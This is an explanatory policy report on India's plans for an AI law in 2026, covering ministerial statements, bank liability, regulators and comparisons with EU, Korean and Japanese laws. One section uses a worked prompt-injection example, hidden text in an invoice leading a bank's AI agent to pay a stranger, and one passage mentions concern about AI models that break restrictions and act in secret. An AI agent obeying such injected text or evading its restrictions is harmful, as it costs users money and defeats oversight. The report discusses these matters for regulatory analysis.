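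Vaishnaw discussed AI again on 14 October at the Bloomberg New Economy Forum, this time as an economic risk. He warned that rapid technological change, disruption to employment from AI and high debt in developed economies could make the world more turbulent, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Vaishnaw Warns Of Global Turbulence From AI Disruptions, Financial Risks* (2026). He said India was strengthening its economic and technological resilience in response. The speech shows that he may include economic harms when he talks about the risks of AI. A safety law could require companies to test their models, but it could do little for a call-centre worker who had lost their job to AI.

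### The "threshold" of 23 October

Vaishnaw made his strongest statement on Friday 23 October, at the NDTV World Summit in New Delhi. Hindustan Times reports that he said the risks of AI had crossed a "threshold" and it was time for India to come up with a law. The consultation paper would now appear in the "coming weeks". On 8 October he had promised it within a month. About two weeks of that month remained, so the new wording did not contradict his promise, but it no longer set a firm deadline.

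At the same summit he did give a timeline for another plan, predicting that within two years India would have mobile phones designed and made in the country under an Indian brand, according to the Telugu newspaper Andhrajyothy's *ఏఐ నియంత్రణకు చట్టం?* (2026).

Regulatory thresholds are usually measurable. MeitY's own rules, for example, impose extra duties on social networks with more than five million registered users. Vaishnaw does not appear to have given a measure of risk or the level it had passed. EconoTimes notes that he did not say why the government had changed its position.

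His remarks support deepfakes as the reason more than any other. On 8 October he said that people were increasingly unable to recognise them. Once most viewers cannot tell a fake from a real recording, advising them to look carefully no longer helps. But he cited no evidence that viewers had reached that point between December 2025 and October 2026, and the government had already responded to deepfakes with the February rules.

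Cybersecurity fits the timing of the earlier change in June better, because the government had spent the spring preparing banks for attacks that use models like Claude Mythos Preview. Vaishnaw also included cybersecurity in the subjects he listed on 8 October, but he is not known to have tied the threshold to Mythos or to any particular attack.

Andhrajyothy links the speech to a third concern, worldwide worry about AI models that break their restrictions and act in secret. It adds that the heads of AI companies are themselves asking governments for strict laws. This explanation is the newspaper's, not the minister's. Vaishnaw did say that AI must always remain under human control, which is consistent with it. But the Guidelines had already made human control one of their principles in November 2025, so he could have said this without any recent incident in mind.

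He may have meant that more organisations now depend on AI, which is perhaps the most natural reading of the speech. EconoTimes reports that he named banking, manufacturing, services, finance and insurance as sectors adopting it rapidly, and according to Andhrajyothy he said that human safety must come first as its use grows. Wider use can raise the total risk even if the models do not change, because a faulty credit-scoring system does more damage at fifty banks than at one. But adoption had been growing for years, so this reading does not explain why the threshold was reached in 2026.

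The answer would help show whom the law would regulate. A government worried mainly about deepfakes would probably add to the duties of platforms and companies that offer image and voice generators. If it feared powerful models that escape control or help attackers, it would have to regulate the developers of those models. If it were concerned about rapid adoption in finance, it would likely place duties on banks and insurers, many of which already have a regulator.

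Whatever Vaishnaw meant by the word, it was consistent with the government's earlier position, because the Guidelines had rejected a separate law based only on the assessment of risks at the time. His argument would be stronger if the government published a new assessment to compare with the earlier one. Figures from the national incident database that the Guidelines had recommended would have been the obvious way to show that India had crossed a threshold.

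### Human oversight and shared principles

Vaishnaw also said on 23 October that human oversight should extend across AI systems and the ways people use them. As a legal duty, this could be trivial or very expensive to meet, depending on what the law required. Suppose a lender's software decides 10,000 loan applications a day. If an employee had to spend five minutes checking each decision, the lender would need more than 100 people working eight-hour days and would lose most of the benefit of the software. If the law required only that someone be able to switch the system off, one person would be enough, but that person would probably not notice when the software wrongly refused an applicant.

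A law could take a middle course, such as requiring human review only when an applicant challenges a refusal. The news reports of the speech don't indicate which of these options Vaishnaw had in mind.

He also urged the countries whose AI ecosystems rank among the world's top three or four to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology. The source is EconoTimes, a small business news site. Its article does not name the countries or the ranking, and it is unclear whether he counted India among them.

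Evaluating a model means testing what it can do and how it fails, which is narrower than regulating the company that made it. Shared tests would be useful to India because many of the models its businesses rely on are foreign. An Indian regulator could then use results from the developer's home country instead of repeating every test. A small group of leading countries could also reach agreement faster than a large international conference. But the countries with the most AI companies might prefer lenient tests, and countries that only use their products would have no part in setting them.

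India would still need a law even if governments agreed on shared principles, because an agreement between governments does not by itself oblige a company to hand over its model for testing or to act on the results. The law could also take much longer if the ministry waited for such an agreement before finishing its proposal.

### Regulation, law and dedicated law

On 8 October Vaishnaw mostly talked about regulation. He wanted a "regulation-focused consultation paper", which he said "will form the basis for the regulations on AI". Business Today's *‘Time has come’* (2026) likewise summarises his message as a call for AI to be regulated. By 23 October he was talking about a law, but this may not mean that the government had moved from rules to a statute in those fifteen days.

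The summer's statements make that unlikely. Vaishnaw had already spoken of a new law in June, and Krishnan said in July that the time had probably come for "separate legislation". The Pioneer reports that Krishnan also said an "additional regulation or law may be needed". He evidently did not distinguish between "regulation" and "law", and Vaishnaw probably did not either. Vaishnaw's speech of 23 October is better understood as a firmer public statement of what he had been saying since June.

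The words still have different legal meanings. "Legislation" normally means an Act of Parliament. "Regulation" can mean state control in general, or a particular set of requirements that a body such as SEBI issues under an Act. "Law" is broader, since Article 13 of the Constitution, which protects fundamental rights, counts rules, regulations and even notifications as law. The government could therefore say that it had brought in a "law" on AI after amending the IT Act or making new rules under it, although few people who heard the speech would have expected only that.

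"Dedicated law" is the most specific of these terms, because it implies a separate Act about AI. Commentators and journalists have used it more freely than ministers. Nadkarni wrote in August that India appeared to be moving closer to a dedicated AI law, and The Pioneer described Krishnan's July remarks as a move toward a "dedicated regulatory framework". Vaishnaw's remarks on 23 October point toward a separate Act, particularly after what he and Krishnan had said in the summer, but they do not rule out a new chapter in the IT Act.

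Some reports also made the work sound more advanced than it was. Aryan's article refers to a "draft consultation paper" and then to what the "draft regulations" will contain, as if the ministry had already written some. The headline of a 24 October report in the Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) says a law and a draft document are coming soon, but the summary beneath it mentions only consultations on legislation. A reader of the headline could reasonably have expected a draft bill, whereas Vaishnaw had promised a paper asking for views.

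The claim that drafting was under way dates from the summer. Krishnan said on 9 July that the government would start drafting, and Nadkarni wrote in August that it was beginning consultations and drafting. She was summarising policy as an outside commentator, so her column does not confirm that officials had written anything. In October Vaishnaw spoke of asking his department for a consultation paper, but he is not known to have said at either event that a bill was being prepared.

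It has not been established that Sood, the Principal Scientific Adviser, went any further in October. On 18 February, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, he said that developers should embed techno-legal safeguards in AI systems during design and development, according to Rediff's *AI Legal Safeguards*. He thought this could help with algorithmic bias, accountability and the ethical use of AI. A law could require such safeguards, but he did not call for one in those remarks. His support for a dedicated law would matter because it would show backing outside MeitY.

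The government also changed what it was asking the public. In the consultation of early 2025, people could still argue about whether India needed binding rules for AI. Vaishnaw publicly backed binding rules before the next consultation opened, saying first that the new paper would form the basis for regulations and then that the risks called for a law. Opponents of a law can still submit objections.

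### What Vaishnaw left open

Taken together, the two speeches say more about why the government wants a law than about what the law would do.

| Question | What Vaishnaw said in October | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Several sectors, including banking and insurance, are adopting AI rapidly | Whether the law would cover every sector, and whether it would bind developers, platforms or organisations that use AI |
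| Duties | Safety comes first, humans must oversee AI, and industry has the primary responsibility | What a company would have to do before or after releasing a system |
| Penalties | No reported proposal | Whether breaches would lead to fines, criminal charges or compensation |
| Regulator | No reported proposal | Whether MeitY, the existing sector regulators or a new body would enforce the law |
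| Timing | A consultation paper within a month, later "in the coming weeks" | When the government would publish a bill or bring it to Parliament |

It is normal for a minister to leave some of these details open before a consultation, and announcing the penalties first would have made the exercise look like a formality. The omission of scope is more surprising, because the government had been precise about it in December 2025, when Prasada ruled out a "horizontal" law. Vaishnaw did not say in October whether he now wanted such a law or a narrower one for the most dangerous systems. Either answer would have helped companies decide whether to prepare for new duties. His list of sectors does not settle the question, because he named them as examples of rapid adoption and set out no obligations for any of them.

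The choice of regulator may be the hardest, because it affects the powers of other ministries. Vaishnaw also heads the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting, so he could probably get the two ministries to share responsibility for synthetic media fairly easily. A body with authority over the AI systems that banks use would be harder to set up, because the finance ministry would have to agree and the Reserve Bank already supervises the banks.

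## What an Indian AI law could contain and the arguments over it

Vaishnaw's October speeches left most of the design of an AI law open, and lawyers, trade bodies and campaigners had been arguing about it since the summer. Much of the argument is about who should be held responsible when an AI system causes a loss.

Suppose an Indian bank's app includes an AI agent built on a general-purpose model that the bank rents from an American developer. A customer gives the agent a standing instruction to pay her household bills. An electrician's invoice for 4,000 rupees arrives with hidden text telling the agent to send 40,000 rupees to a stranger, and the agent sends the money. This attack, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives its instructions and documents as one stream of text, so it can treat a sentence in an invoice as an instruction from its user.

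### Who pays for the agent's mistake under present law

Banking rules protect the customer fairly well. On 24 June 2026 the Reserve Bank of India issued binding directions on fraudulent electronic payments for seven classes of bank, covering payments made from 1 January 2027 (*RBI Issues Amendment Directions on 'Review of Framework of Limiting Customer Liability'*, 2026). The version for rural banks, *Regional Rural Banks – Responsible Business Conduct Third Amendment Directions* (2026), requires the bank to prove that a customer is liable. It also treats "system malfunctions" and security breaches that lead to unauthorised payments as negligence by the bank. If the hijacked agent counts as either, the customer owes nothing, however late she complains, and the bank must refund the money with effect from the day it left her account.

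The directions for commercial banks follow the same scheme, according to Economic Laws Practice's *RBI Tightens Customer Protection Framework for Fraudulent Electronic Banking Transactions* (2026). The older rules, which still cover payments made before January, also put the burden of proof on the bank. In 2026 the Bombay High Court relied on them in ordering HDFC Bank to repay about 3.8 million rupees that a customer lost when criminals took over his phone number. The court held that the bank could not refuse repayment just by showing that its system had generated a one-time password. By the same reasoning, showing that its agent was properly logged in would not be enough for a bank to defeat this customer's claim.

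The bank's best defence is that she authorised the payment by telling the agent to pay her bills. The Reserve Bank of India's March 2026 draft for commercial banks defined authorised payments to include those approved through a standing instruction. The final directions for rural banks contain no such definition, so a court would have to decide what her instruction covered. It probably did not cover paying a thief, but the answer is less clear if the agent overpays the real electrician.

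The bank could also blame the model. The directions recognise a "third-party breach", a failure that lies with neither the bank nor the customer, and give payment gateways and telecom companies as examples. They do not mention AI developers, but the list is not exhaustive. After a third-party breach, the customer is certain of a refund only if she reports the payment within five calendar days.

The Reserve Bank of India's separate June draft, *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), would make a bank accountable for the outcomes of every model it uses, including models it buys from others. That favours treating the failure as the bank's own. The draft also proposes controls against prompt injection, a way to switch an agent off, and human help for any customer who asks for it. But this is draft guidance, and accountability to a supervisor does not by itself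 decide a customer's claim.

She would be in a weaker position if she had chosen an outside assistant and given it her banking password. The directions treat giving credentials to "another person" as negligence by the customer. It is unclear whether software counts as a person here, but the bank would certainly argue that it does. If the bank won, she would have to rely on a temporary scheme for small losses, which pays 85% of the loss or 25,000 rupees, whichever is less, and only once in a lifetime. She would have to report the fraud to both the bank and the national cybercrime service within five days. On a loss of 40,000 rupees, she would get back 25,000.

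The law is least clear about the American developer. Once the bank has refunded the customer, it can recover money from the developer only if their contract or negligence law allows it, and software suppliers commonly limit their liability. The Reserve Bank wants such contracts to give banks technical documentation and let both the bank and its supervisor audit the model, but it did not propose that they include compensation. A small rural bank may not get even audit rights from a large foreign supplier, over which the Reserve Bank has no direct authority.

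### Models, uses or both

A law could regulate the use of AI, in this case letting software move a customer's money, or regulate the model before any bank rents it. Most of the industry and legal opinion published in India since July favours regulating uses. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small software developers, wrote to Vaishnaw, the chair of AIGEG, on 16 July to ask for rules on harmful conduct "rather than the underlying technology". It argued that the risk depends on what a system does, not on whether it uses AI.

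Bose, Paladugu and Sharma (2026), of Jindal Global Law School, also prefer separate rules written by experts in each sector. They think a law for the whole economy may come too early, since Indian businesses are still experimenting with AI. They also worry about too many overlapping rules, because the data protection law already covers some of the Competition Commission's work and a proposed Digital Competition Bill would add more restrictions.

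Rules on uses work well when the user can control the technology. A bank can limit how much its AI agent may spend, but it cannot retrain the underlying model. A weakness in that model affects every bank that rents it, and the developer could reduce it for all of them at once. Rules on uses also miss some dangers. No sector regulator oversees a criminal who uses a model to search for flaws in banking software, which was the danger that worried the government in the spring. IANS reported in July that policymakers were working on a framework for the risks of frontier models that would leave start-ups and researchers some flexibility, so the law will probably regulate at least some models.

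The drafters would then have to say which ones. Lawmakers abroad have used training compute, the total number of calculations that went into training a model. For a standard language model it is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is just under the 10²⁵ above which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and far below South Korea's threshold of 10²⁶.

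Compute is easy to estimate before a model is released but a poor guide to how dangerous the model is. Developers get more capability from the same compute each year, and a small model built to find software flaws may be more dangerous than a large one built to chat. Testing what a model can do is more accurate but costs more. A sensible compromise would use compute to decide which developers have to run the tests, and base any further duties on the results.

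### Duties for developers, deployers and platforms

If the law covers both models and uses, it has to divide duties among the companies involved. The Association for Competitive Technology wants each duty to fall on whoever has the knowledge and ability to reduce the risk. In the bank's case, the developer could test how often the model follows hidden instructions and tell its customers the results. The bank could require the customer's approval before the agent pays anyone new. The email service that carried the invoice could do very little. Platforms matter much more for deepfakes, where MeitY has already given them duties.

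Many Indian start-ups adapt other companies' models, and the law would have to say when such a start-up becomes a developer. If any change to a model were enough, a five-person firm that fine-tuned a foreign model on banking vocabulary might have to document training data it had never seen. A law that never treated these companies as developers would let a company remove a model's safeguards and still claim to be only a user.

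Opposition MPs have concentrated on platforms and chatbots. Manish Tewari, a Congress member, asked about the legal status of chatbots and proposed an Online Child Safety Bill. It would require platforms to anticipate risks to children and design their services to reduce them. It would also strengthen enforcement and provide help for those harmed. Baijayant Panda, of the ruling party, proposed a bill requiring children under 13 to get a parent's permission before opening a social media or gaming account. Nadkarni does not expect Parliament to take up either bill. Still, members on both sides evidently accept binding duties on online services, and a design duty like Tewari's, if it covered chatbots, would address the psychological harm Vaishnaw mentioned better than a takedown rule could.

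The most common objection to such duties is that they would burden start-ups. The Association for Competitive Technology said that small teams have no compliance staff and will remove useful features if liability is too broad. It added that even regulatory sandboxes can exclude small firms if the reporting requirements are too heavy. Bose and colleagues cite a survey by the newspaper Mint in which Indian start-ups worried more about data rules than about AI itself. They take this as a sign that regulation is already holding back investment, although a survey of worries does not measure how much investment a rule prevents.

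These costs are real, but start-ups bear some of the same burden without a law. A foreign developer can disclaim liability in its terms of service, and a bank can insist that the start-up that built its AI agent cover any losses. The start-up then carries the risk of a model it cannot inspect. Many start-ups would be better off if the law made developers test their models and disclose the weaknesses. The association's own principle that responsibility should follow control supports such a requirement.

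The law could reduce the remaining costs by accepting international standards, as the association asks, so that a firm does the paperwork once for several countries. Exempting every small company would go too far, because a small company can build a credit-scoring system that wrongly rejects thousands of people.

Some large companies seem content with the present approach. On 13 October, five days after Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper, Sandip Patel, IBM's head for India and South Asia, praised the country for regulating AI without stifling innovation or investment and called AI governance critical, according to IANS's *India regulating AI without stifling innovation and investment* (2026). He was praising what India had done so far, so his remarks are not evidence of support for a statute.

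### Testing and incident reports for frontier models

For the most capable models, the main choice is between voluntary promises, compulsory testing by developers and government approval before release. One example of voluntary promises is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a safety pact that President Trump and leading technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. Industry experts in India did not want to copy it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026). They asked for a framework suited to India's languages, its scale and its many companies that build applications, but disagreed about whether voluntary measures would be enough.

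Their point about languages is a good reason for India to run its own tests, whatever the legal form. Developers have much less training data in most Indian languages than in English. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language, which American testers could easily miss.

Pavan Duggal, a Supreme Court lawyer, has argued most insistently for binding rules. *India Urged to Establish Agentic AI Laws to Safeguard Sovereignty* (Chundawat, 2026) reports his view that people in India tend to act only when the law forces them to. Duggal wants a law specifically on AI agents, which he says no country has yet passed, and notes that Singapore's guidelines on them are voluntary. Banks usually follow the Reserve Bank's non-binding advice, but the Reserve Bank also licenses them. No Indian authority has similar power over frontier AI developers, so Duggal's argument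 is strongest for these companies.

An article in The Sunday Guardian proposed a legal duty for providers of high-risk systems and large general-purpose models to assess risks before deployment, on significant updates and after reports of serious incidents. The requirement for updates is valuable because a developer can change a rented model overnight, and an agent that passed a bank's tests may then behave differently. In its draft, the Reserve Bank also tells banks to consider changes that a provider makes.

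Requiring government approval before release would be stricter, but the March 2024 advisory showed how badly this can go when officials have neither a clear standard nor the staff to apply one. Nadkarni reports that the IndiaAI Safety Institute is developing evaluation methods and that the government supports thirteen research projects in areas such as bias and deepfake detection. This work is a useful base for checking developers' results, but India would need far more to build an agency that could examine every major model before release without delaying Indian users' access by months.

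The drafters must also decide whether reporting failures should be voluntary or compulsory. Nasscom welcomed the non-punitive incident system in the Guidelines, according to The Week's *AI Governance Guidelines balanced innovation-centred Nasscom* (2025). CERT-In already requires organisations to report cyberattacks within six hours, including attacks on AI systems, so the bank would have to report the poisoned invoice. No equally clear duty would apply if the bank's agent had misread an honest invoice without an attack, though a warning would help other banks just as much.

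A new law could cover both cases and keep most of what Nasscom wants by penalising companies for hiding a serious failure rather than for having one. The reports would need to stay confidential until the developer had fixed the problem, because criminals could use a published description to exploit the weakness.

AI safety researchers have been less prominent in this debate than lawyers and trade bodies. But Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026) argued in September that India should use legislation to shape AI safety at home and set an example for other emerging economies. A requirement to share test results with the Indian institute would serve both aims better than a general declaration of principles.

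### Liability and redress

Testing reduces accidents but does not compensate the people harmed when they still happen. EY's *AI governance guidelines* argues for leaving compensation to the courts because established principles of negligence, though slow, are "more resilient than new, unproven rules". Judges can adapt those principles to cases that lawmakers did not foresee. But someone who has lost 40,000 rupees cannot afford years of litigation against an American company, and most of the evidence about what went wrong is on the company's servers.

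Bank customers are well protected because the Reserve Bank set specific rules instead of leaving them to rely on the law of negligence. It put the burden of proof on the bank, gave banks at most 45 days to settle a domestic complaint, and required them to refund a customer even when a third party was at fault, provided she reports the payment within five days. An AI law could extend these three protections to people harmed by an insurer's or a hospital's software. That would help ordinary people more than a general right to sue, though it suits financial losses better than medical injuries, where the cause is often disputed.

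Companies would still have to divide the loss among themselves. If the law made the bank and the developer jointly liable, the bank would repay the customer's 40,000 rupees and then claim a share from the developer. Suppose a court held the developer 70% responsible for not disclosing the weakness it knew about, and the bank 30% responsible for letting the agent pay strangers. The developer would owe the bank 28,000 rupees.

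Developers might respond by raising prices or by forbidding customers to use their models for payments. The Association for Competitive Technology warns that broad liability leads companies to limit what a product can do instead of making it safer. A narrower rule would make the developer liable only when it had failed to meet a specific duty, such as testing or disclosure. This would be a form of the graded liability that Nasscom supported in 2025. It would give developers a reason to meet the duty without making them liable for all harm caused by what their customers build.

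### A new regulator or the existing ones

In November 2025, before the government changed its position, Nasscom wanted sector regulators to keep the lead in enforcement and welcomed the Guidelines for avoiding "an over-centralised regulator", The Week reported. Prokerala's *Nasscom calls for practical implementation of AI governance* (2026) reports that in June 2026, at a meeting with the United Nations human rights office, Nasscom called for governance to move from principles to practical implementation. It did not ask for a statute. By contrast, Duggal wants a National AI Accountability Authority, according to New Kerala's *India Needs Dedicated AI Law to Tackle Emerging Risks* (2026).

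The Reserve Bank's draft on models is good evidence for Nasscom's side because it is far more specific than anything MeitY has proposed. It would require a committee of a bank's board to approve each high-risk model, and the bank to validate a supplier's model independently even if the supplier had already certified it. DSCI's *Brief on RBI's Draft Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management* (2026) welcomed the draft and told financial firms that "the era of informal AI adoption is over". Bose and colleagues are more doubtful, because nobody yet knows how much the controls will cost banks or whether customers will pay for them.

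But the Reserve Bank can reach a model's developer only through its contract with a bank. If the insurance, health and securities regulators took the same approach, a developer could face four sets of questions about the same model. No regulator would question a developer whose model caused harm outside those sectors.

A small central body for the most capable models, with existing regulators in charge of their own sectors, would solve most of this. The body would need some independence from MeitY, which promotes the AI industry and buys its computing power, and so would hesitate to find a favoured Indian model unsafe. The Data Protection Board is a poor precedent because the central government appoints its members.

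### Reaching developers outside India

A law that bound only companies established in India would miss the most important developers and put Indian ones at a disadvantage. The usual solution is to cover anyone who offers a service to people in the country, as the DPDP Act does for personal data. Enforcing such a rule abroad is harder, but India could require large foreign developers to appoint a local representative who receives orders and is responsible for fines, or it could forbid banks and government departments to buy from developers that do not comply.

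The second method is probably more effective, because losing customers matters more to a developer than a fine that a foreign court may not enforce. In the bank's case, the American company would have to accept audits and incident reporting before it could sell to any Indian bank, so a small rural bank would no longer have to negotiate those terms alone. But some developers might keep their best models out of India instead, which would hurt the start-ups that depend on them.

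That fear has some basis, since American limits on access to advanced models already worried Indian commentators. Tiwari (2026), in *India's AI Reckoning*, lists those limits among the events that ended the government's faith in self-regulation. Bose and colleagues suggest that the episode over Claude Mythos may have made India realise that it had no say in the rules others were deciding. A law would give India something to negotiate with, but it could not compel a company to sell there. Duties similar to those developers already meet in Europe would be the least likely to drive them away.

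### Government use and exemptions

In *Why India urgently needs a legal framework to regulate Artificial Intelligence*, Vij (2024), a retired police officer, expects AI to help the police sort crime data and find patterns. The government is so both a large user of AI and its prospective regulator, but most of the duties discussed so far would apply to companies.

Global Voices' *India's race to adopt AI sparks a deeper question* (2026) describes how police monitored the area around the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Cameras matched faces in live video against databases that included repeat protesters. More than 20,000 personnel relied on the system, which they ran from 32 control rooms. JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) reports that Amnesty International criticised the summit for failing to curb biometric surveillance and predictive policing, and said that voluntary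 pledges do not replace enforceable regulation.

The most persuasive Indian argument for applying an AI law to the government concerns food subsidies. *From Guidelines to Law* (Pattanaik, 2026) describes a widow in Hyderabad who lost her subsidised rice because a computer system run by the state of Telangana confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner of a similar name. The system removed thousands of families from the rolls, and the families then had to prove they were poor. No law required an official to explain the decision or review it. Pattanaik argues that an AI Act should hold the government to the same standard as business, and that the content of the law matters more than whether it passes.

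Governments usually answer that police and intelligence agencies cannot reveal how they work. This is a fair reason to keep details of an investigation secret, but it does not apply to decisions about ration cards. The DPDP Act already lets the central government exempt its own agencies on grounds such as security and public order, and drafters might be tempted to copy that clause. A narrower exemption could keep operational details secret but require an independent official to approve each surveillance system and review its errors. Bar and Bench's *Between Brussels and Washington, can India script its own AI destiny?* opposes a large AI law for now but still calls for independent audits and human oversight of AI in policing, credit scoring and welfare.

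The wording of an exemption also matters to the bank's customer. State Bank of India, the country's largest bank, is majority-owned by the government. If the law exempted "government bodies" without defining them, her rights over failures by the developer or the bank could depend on who owned the bank.

### Whether a law would widen state control over speech

Civil-liberties groups want binding rules for some AI systems but distrust the government's rules on content. After the Guidelines came out, the Internet Freedom Foundation asked for "binding duties for high-risk AI systems" in an article in The Wire. When MeitY issued the deepfake rules in February 2026, the foundation said they violated digital rights and contained sweeping prohibitions that were not in the consultation draft, according to NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection for Users*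 (2026). These positions are consistent because a duty to remove posts restrains everyone who uses the platform, unlike a duty to test a welfare algorithm, which restrains the people who run it.

MeitY proposed further amendments in the spring, which drew a wider protest. The Editors Guild of India and DIGIPUB, an association of digital news publishers, demanded their unconditional withdrawal, and the Software Freedom Law Centre warned of "unprecedented amounts of digital censorship", Nadkarni reported. In its *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Intermediary Guidelines* (2026), the Global Network Initiative asked the government to withdraw the draft or revise it substantially. All these objections came before the October speeches, but they show what such groups are likely to look for in an AI bill.

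An AI law could affect speech more deeply than a takedown rule. A takedown removes something already published, and the person who published it usually knows and can protest. A developer that fears a penalty for "harmful" answers can train its chatbot to avoid all criticism of politicians, and users will never see what it would otherwise have written. The government's reaction to Gemini's answer about the prime minister in 2024 gives this concern some basis.

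The best reply is that the ministry already has much of this power and uses it without a vote in Parliament. Pattanaik points out that a single ministry writes the rules under the IT Act, so it can easily issue or reverse them. Parliament can annul the rules only after they are issued. A statute could set new limits by defining safety duties to exclude lawful opinion, requiring written reasons for every order and letting an independent tribunal hear appeals.

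Whether it would do so depends on the text. The IT Act is itself a statute, and its broad wording lets the ministry make rules that critics call censorship. A bill that left the government to define "harm" later would justify the groups' fears. Keeping content out of the AI regulator's powers would answer most of those fears and still allow duties to test models, report failures and compensate people.

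### The European, South Korean and Japanese laws

All three laws were in force by December 2026, but they differ greatly in how much they compel.

| | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act | Japan's AI promotion law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Bans a few uses, sets detailed duties for high-risk uses and separate ones for general-purpose models | Requires risk management for "high-impact" AI, notices and labels for generative AI, and safety measures for the largest models | Sets up a national strategy and lets the government investigate harm and issue guidance |
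| Largest fine | 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 30 million won, about 20,000 dollars | None |
| Foreign companies | Covered if they sell in the EU or if people use their systems' output there | Covered if they affect Korean users, and large ones must appoint a local representative | Expected to cooperate with the government |
| Status | Bans since February 2025, general-purpose model duties since August 2025, most high-risk duties postponed | In force since 22 January 2026, with at least a year's grace before fines | Fully in force since September 2025 |

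The EU had planned to apply most of its duties for high-risk AI in August 2026, but postponed them, mainly because the technical standards setting out how companies could comply were not ready. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. An Indian law with similar duties would face the same problem, so it would help if its drafters started on the standards before setting the dates.

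Pattanaik recommends borrowing the EU's risk-based design and learning from its mistakes. Tiwari suggests studying both the EU's tiers and South Korea's law, and wants India's version to protect workers. South Korea's small fines and grace period would suit the government's wish not to frighten start-ups, but a $20,000 fine is negligible for a frontier developer. The South Korean law's provision for a local representative would probably be more useful to India.

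The European, South Korean and Japanese laws would not settle the bank's dispute with its supplier. The European list of high-risk uses includes software that judges whether a person is creditworthy, but probably not a payment agent. European law would require the developer to document its model and, if the model were among the most powerful, to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI in 2025. South Korea's law concentrates on safety and transparency, and Japan's imposes no penalties. If India wants to decide how a bank and a model developer share a loss, it will have to write its own rules.

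Indian officials have been clearer about what they do not want than about what they want. IANS reported in July that they do not intend to copy either the EU's Act or the early American approach, though Krishnan's remark about American limits on frontier models is closer to approval than anything he is reported to have said about the European law. He also said India needs safeguards that AI platforms "must follow". A law like Japan's would not provide them, because it would not fine companies that ignored the government's guidance. Officials seem to have said little in public about South Korea's Act, although its mix of binding duties and light penalties is perhaps the closest of the three to what they describe.

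## The delayed consultation paper and the steps to an Act

The public cannot comment formally on any of these choices until MeitY publishes its consultation paper. On 8 October, Vaishnaw promised the paper by 7 November, but the ministry had still not published it as of 6 December.

### The reason MeitY gave

Hindustan Times reported on 6 December that MeitY had cited developments in advanced AI models as the reason for the delay. The newspaper added, as background and not as the ministry's reason, that the delay came "amid global concerns over AI and encryption".

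The concerns about encryption were only days old. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government. Shao (2026), in *Days after Anthropic’s cryptography breakthrough*, reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems on 2 December to move faster to quantum-safe encryption. The companies said that the weaknesses do not affect the new post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public, but they plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than intended.

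India had begun to prepare its banks before the American warning. The Reserve Bank had set up a committee on quantum-safe finance, Q-SAFE, which includes a representative of MeitY, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Threat* (2026). The editorial does not connect the committee with the AI law.

MeitY may have missed its original deadline simply because the paper was too much to write in the time available. Vaishnaw said on 8 October that he would ask his department for it, so officials probably had a month to write most of it. It also had to be more than a list of questions, since Hindustan Times reported that it would form the foundation of India's techno-legal framework for AI. General progress in AI models might also explain the delay, but news about encryption cannot, because the NSA's warning came 25 days after the deadline.

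MeitY's reason for the delay has some merit. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the US government closely about what to disclose and when. An Indian law could require developers to give India similar notice when a model finds a weakness that affects its banks, and a paper drafted in October might not have covered this. But a consultation paper doesn't have to resolve every issue it covers, and MeitY could have added a supplement after publishing it. Developers will keep releasing more capable models, so a ministry that waits for the technology to settle may never publish.

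### Parliament's calendar in December

Parliament was busy with other matters. On 26 November the government proposed recalling the Lok Sabha on 30 November and the Rajya Sabha on 2 December, according to The New Indian Express' *Centre seeks to reconvene Lok Sabha on Nov 30* (2026). By 3 December members had approved three bills on redrawing constituencies and reserving seats for women, and the president ended the monsoon session the next day, according to Prokerala's *Winter Session of Parliament to commence on Dec 21*.

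The winter session will run from 21 to 30 December, which leaves at most seven working days after excluding Christmas Day and the weekend. The government's priority is approval for extra spending, according to Nagaland Post's *Parl Winter Session from Dec 21-Dec 30* (2026). Rastogi (2026) notes in *Parliament Winter Session* that the government had not published a detailed agenda as of 4 December. An AI bill would be very surprising, because the ministry has not yet published its consultation questions. Members could use the session to ask when the consultation paper will appear. If a minister gave a date, the committees that track promises made in Parliament could hold the government to it.

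### From a paper to a bill

Once the paper is out, the public will need time to respond. Including extensions, two earlier consultations on AI each lasted nearly two months. MeitY took comments on the draft Guidelines from 6 January to 27 February 2025. The commerce ministry opened its copyright paper for comment on 9 December 2025, allowing 30 days and then adding another 30, according to Storyboard18's *DPIIT extends consultation on generative AI–copyright framework till February 6* (2026).

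MeitY would then decide what it wants and instruct the Law Ministry's legislative drafters. Officials can start drafting before the comments arrive, and Krishnan said in July that drafting would begin. But they cannot finish before ministers choose whom the law will regulate and who will enforce it.

A second round of comment should follow. Under the government's 2014 Pre-Legislative Consultation Policy, a ministry should publish a draft bill, or at least its essential elements, for a minimum of 30 days. The ministry should also explain why the law is needed, roughly what it would cost and how it would affect people's rights and livelihoods. It should then publish a summary of the comments and include it in the papers for the Cabinet.

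MeitY could save some time by relying on the words "essential elements". If its consultation paper described the proposed duties, penalties and regulator in enough detail, the ministry could argue that it had already met the policy and skip a separate consultation on the draft. This would serve the public poorly, because much of a law's effect depends on definitions and exemptions that only a full text contains.

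Ministries can also avoid the policy easily. It lets them skip consultation if they record their reasons for the Cabinet. The policy is the government's instruction to itself, not an Act, so a company could not expect a court to strike down an AI law merely because MeitY had ignored the policy.

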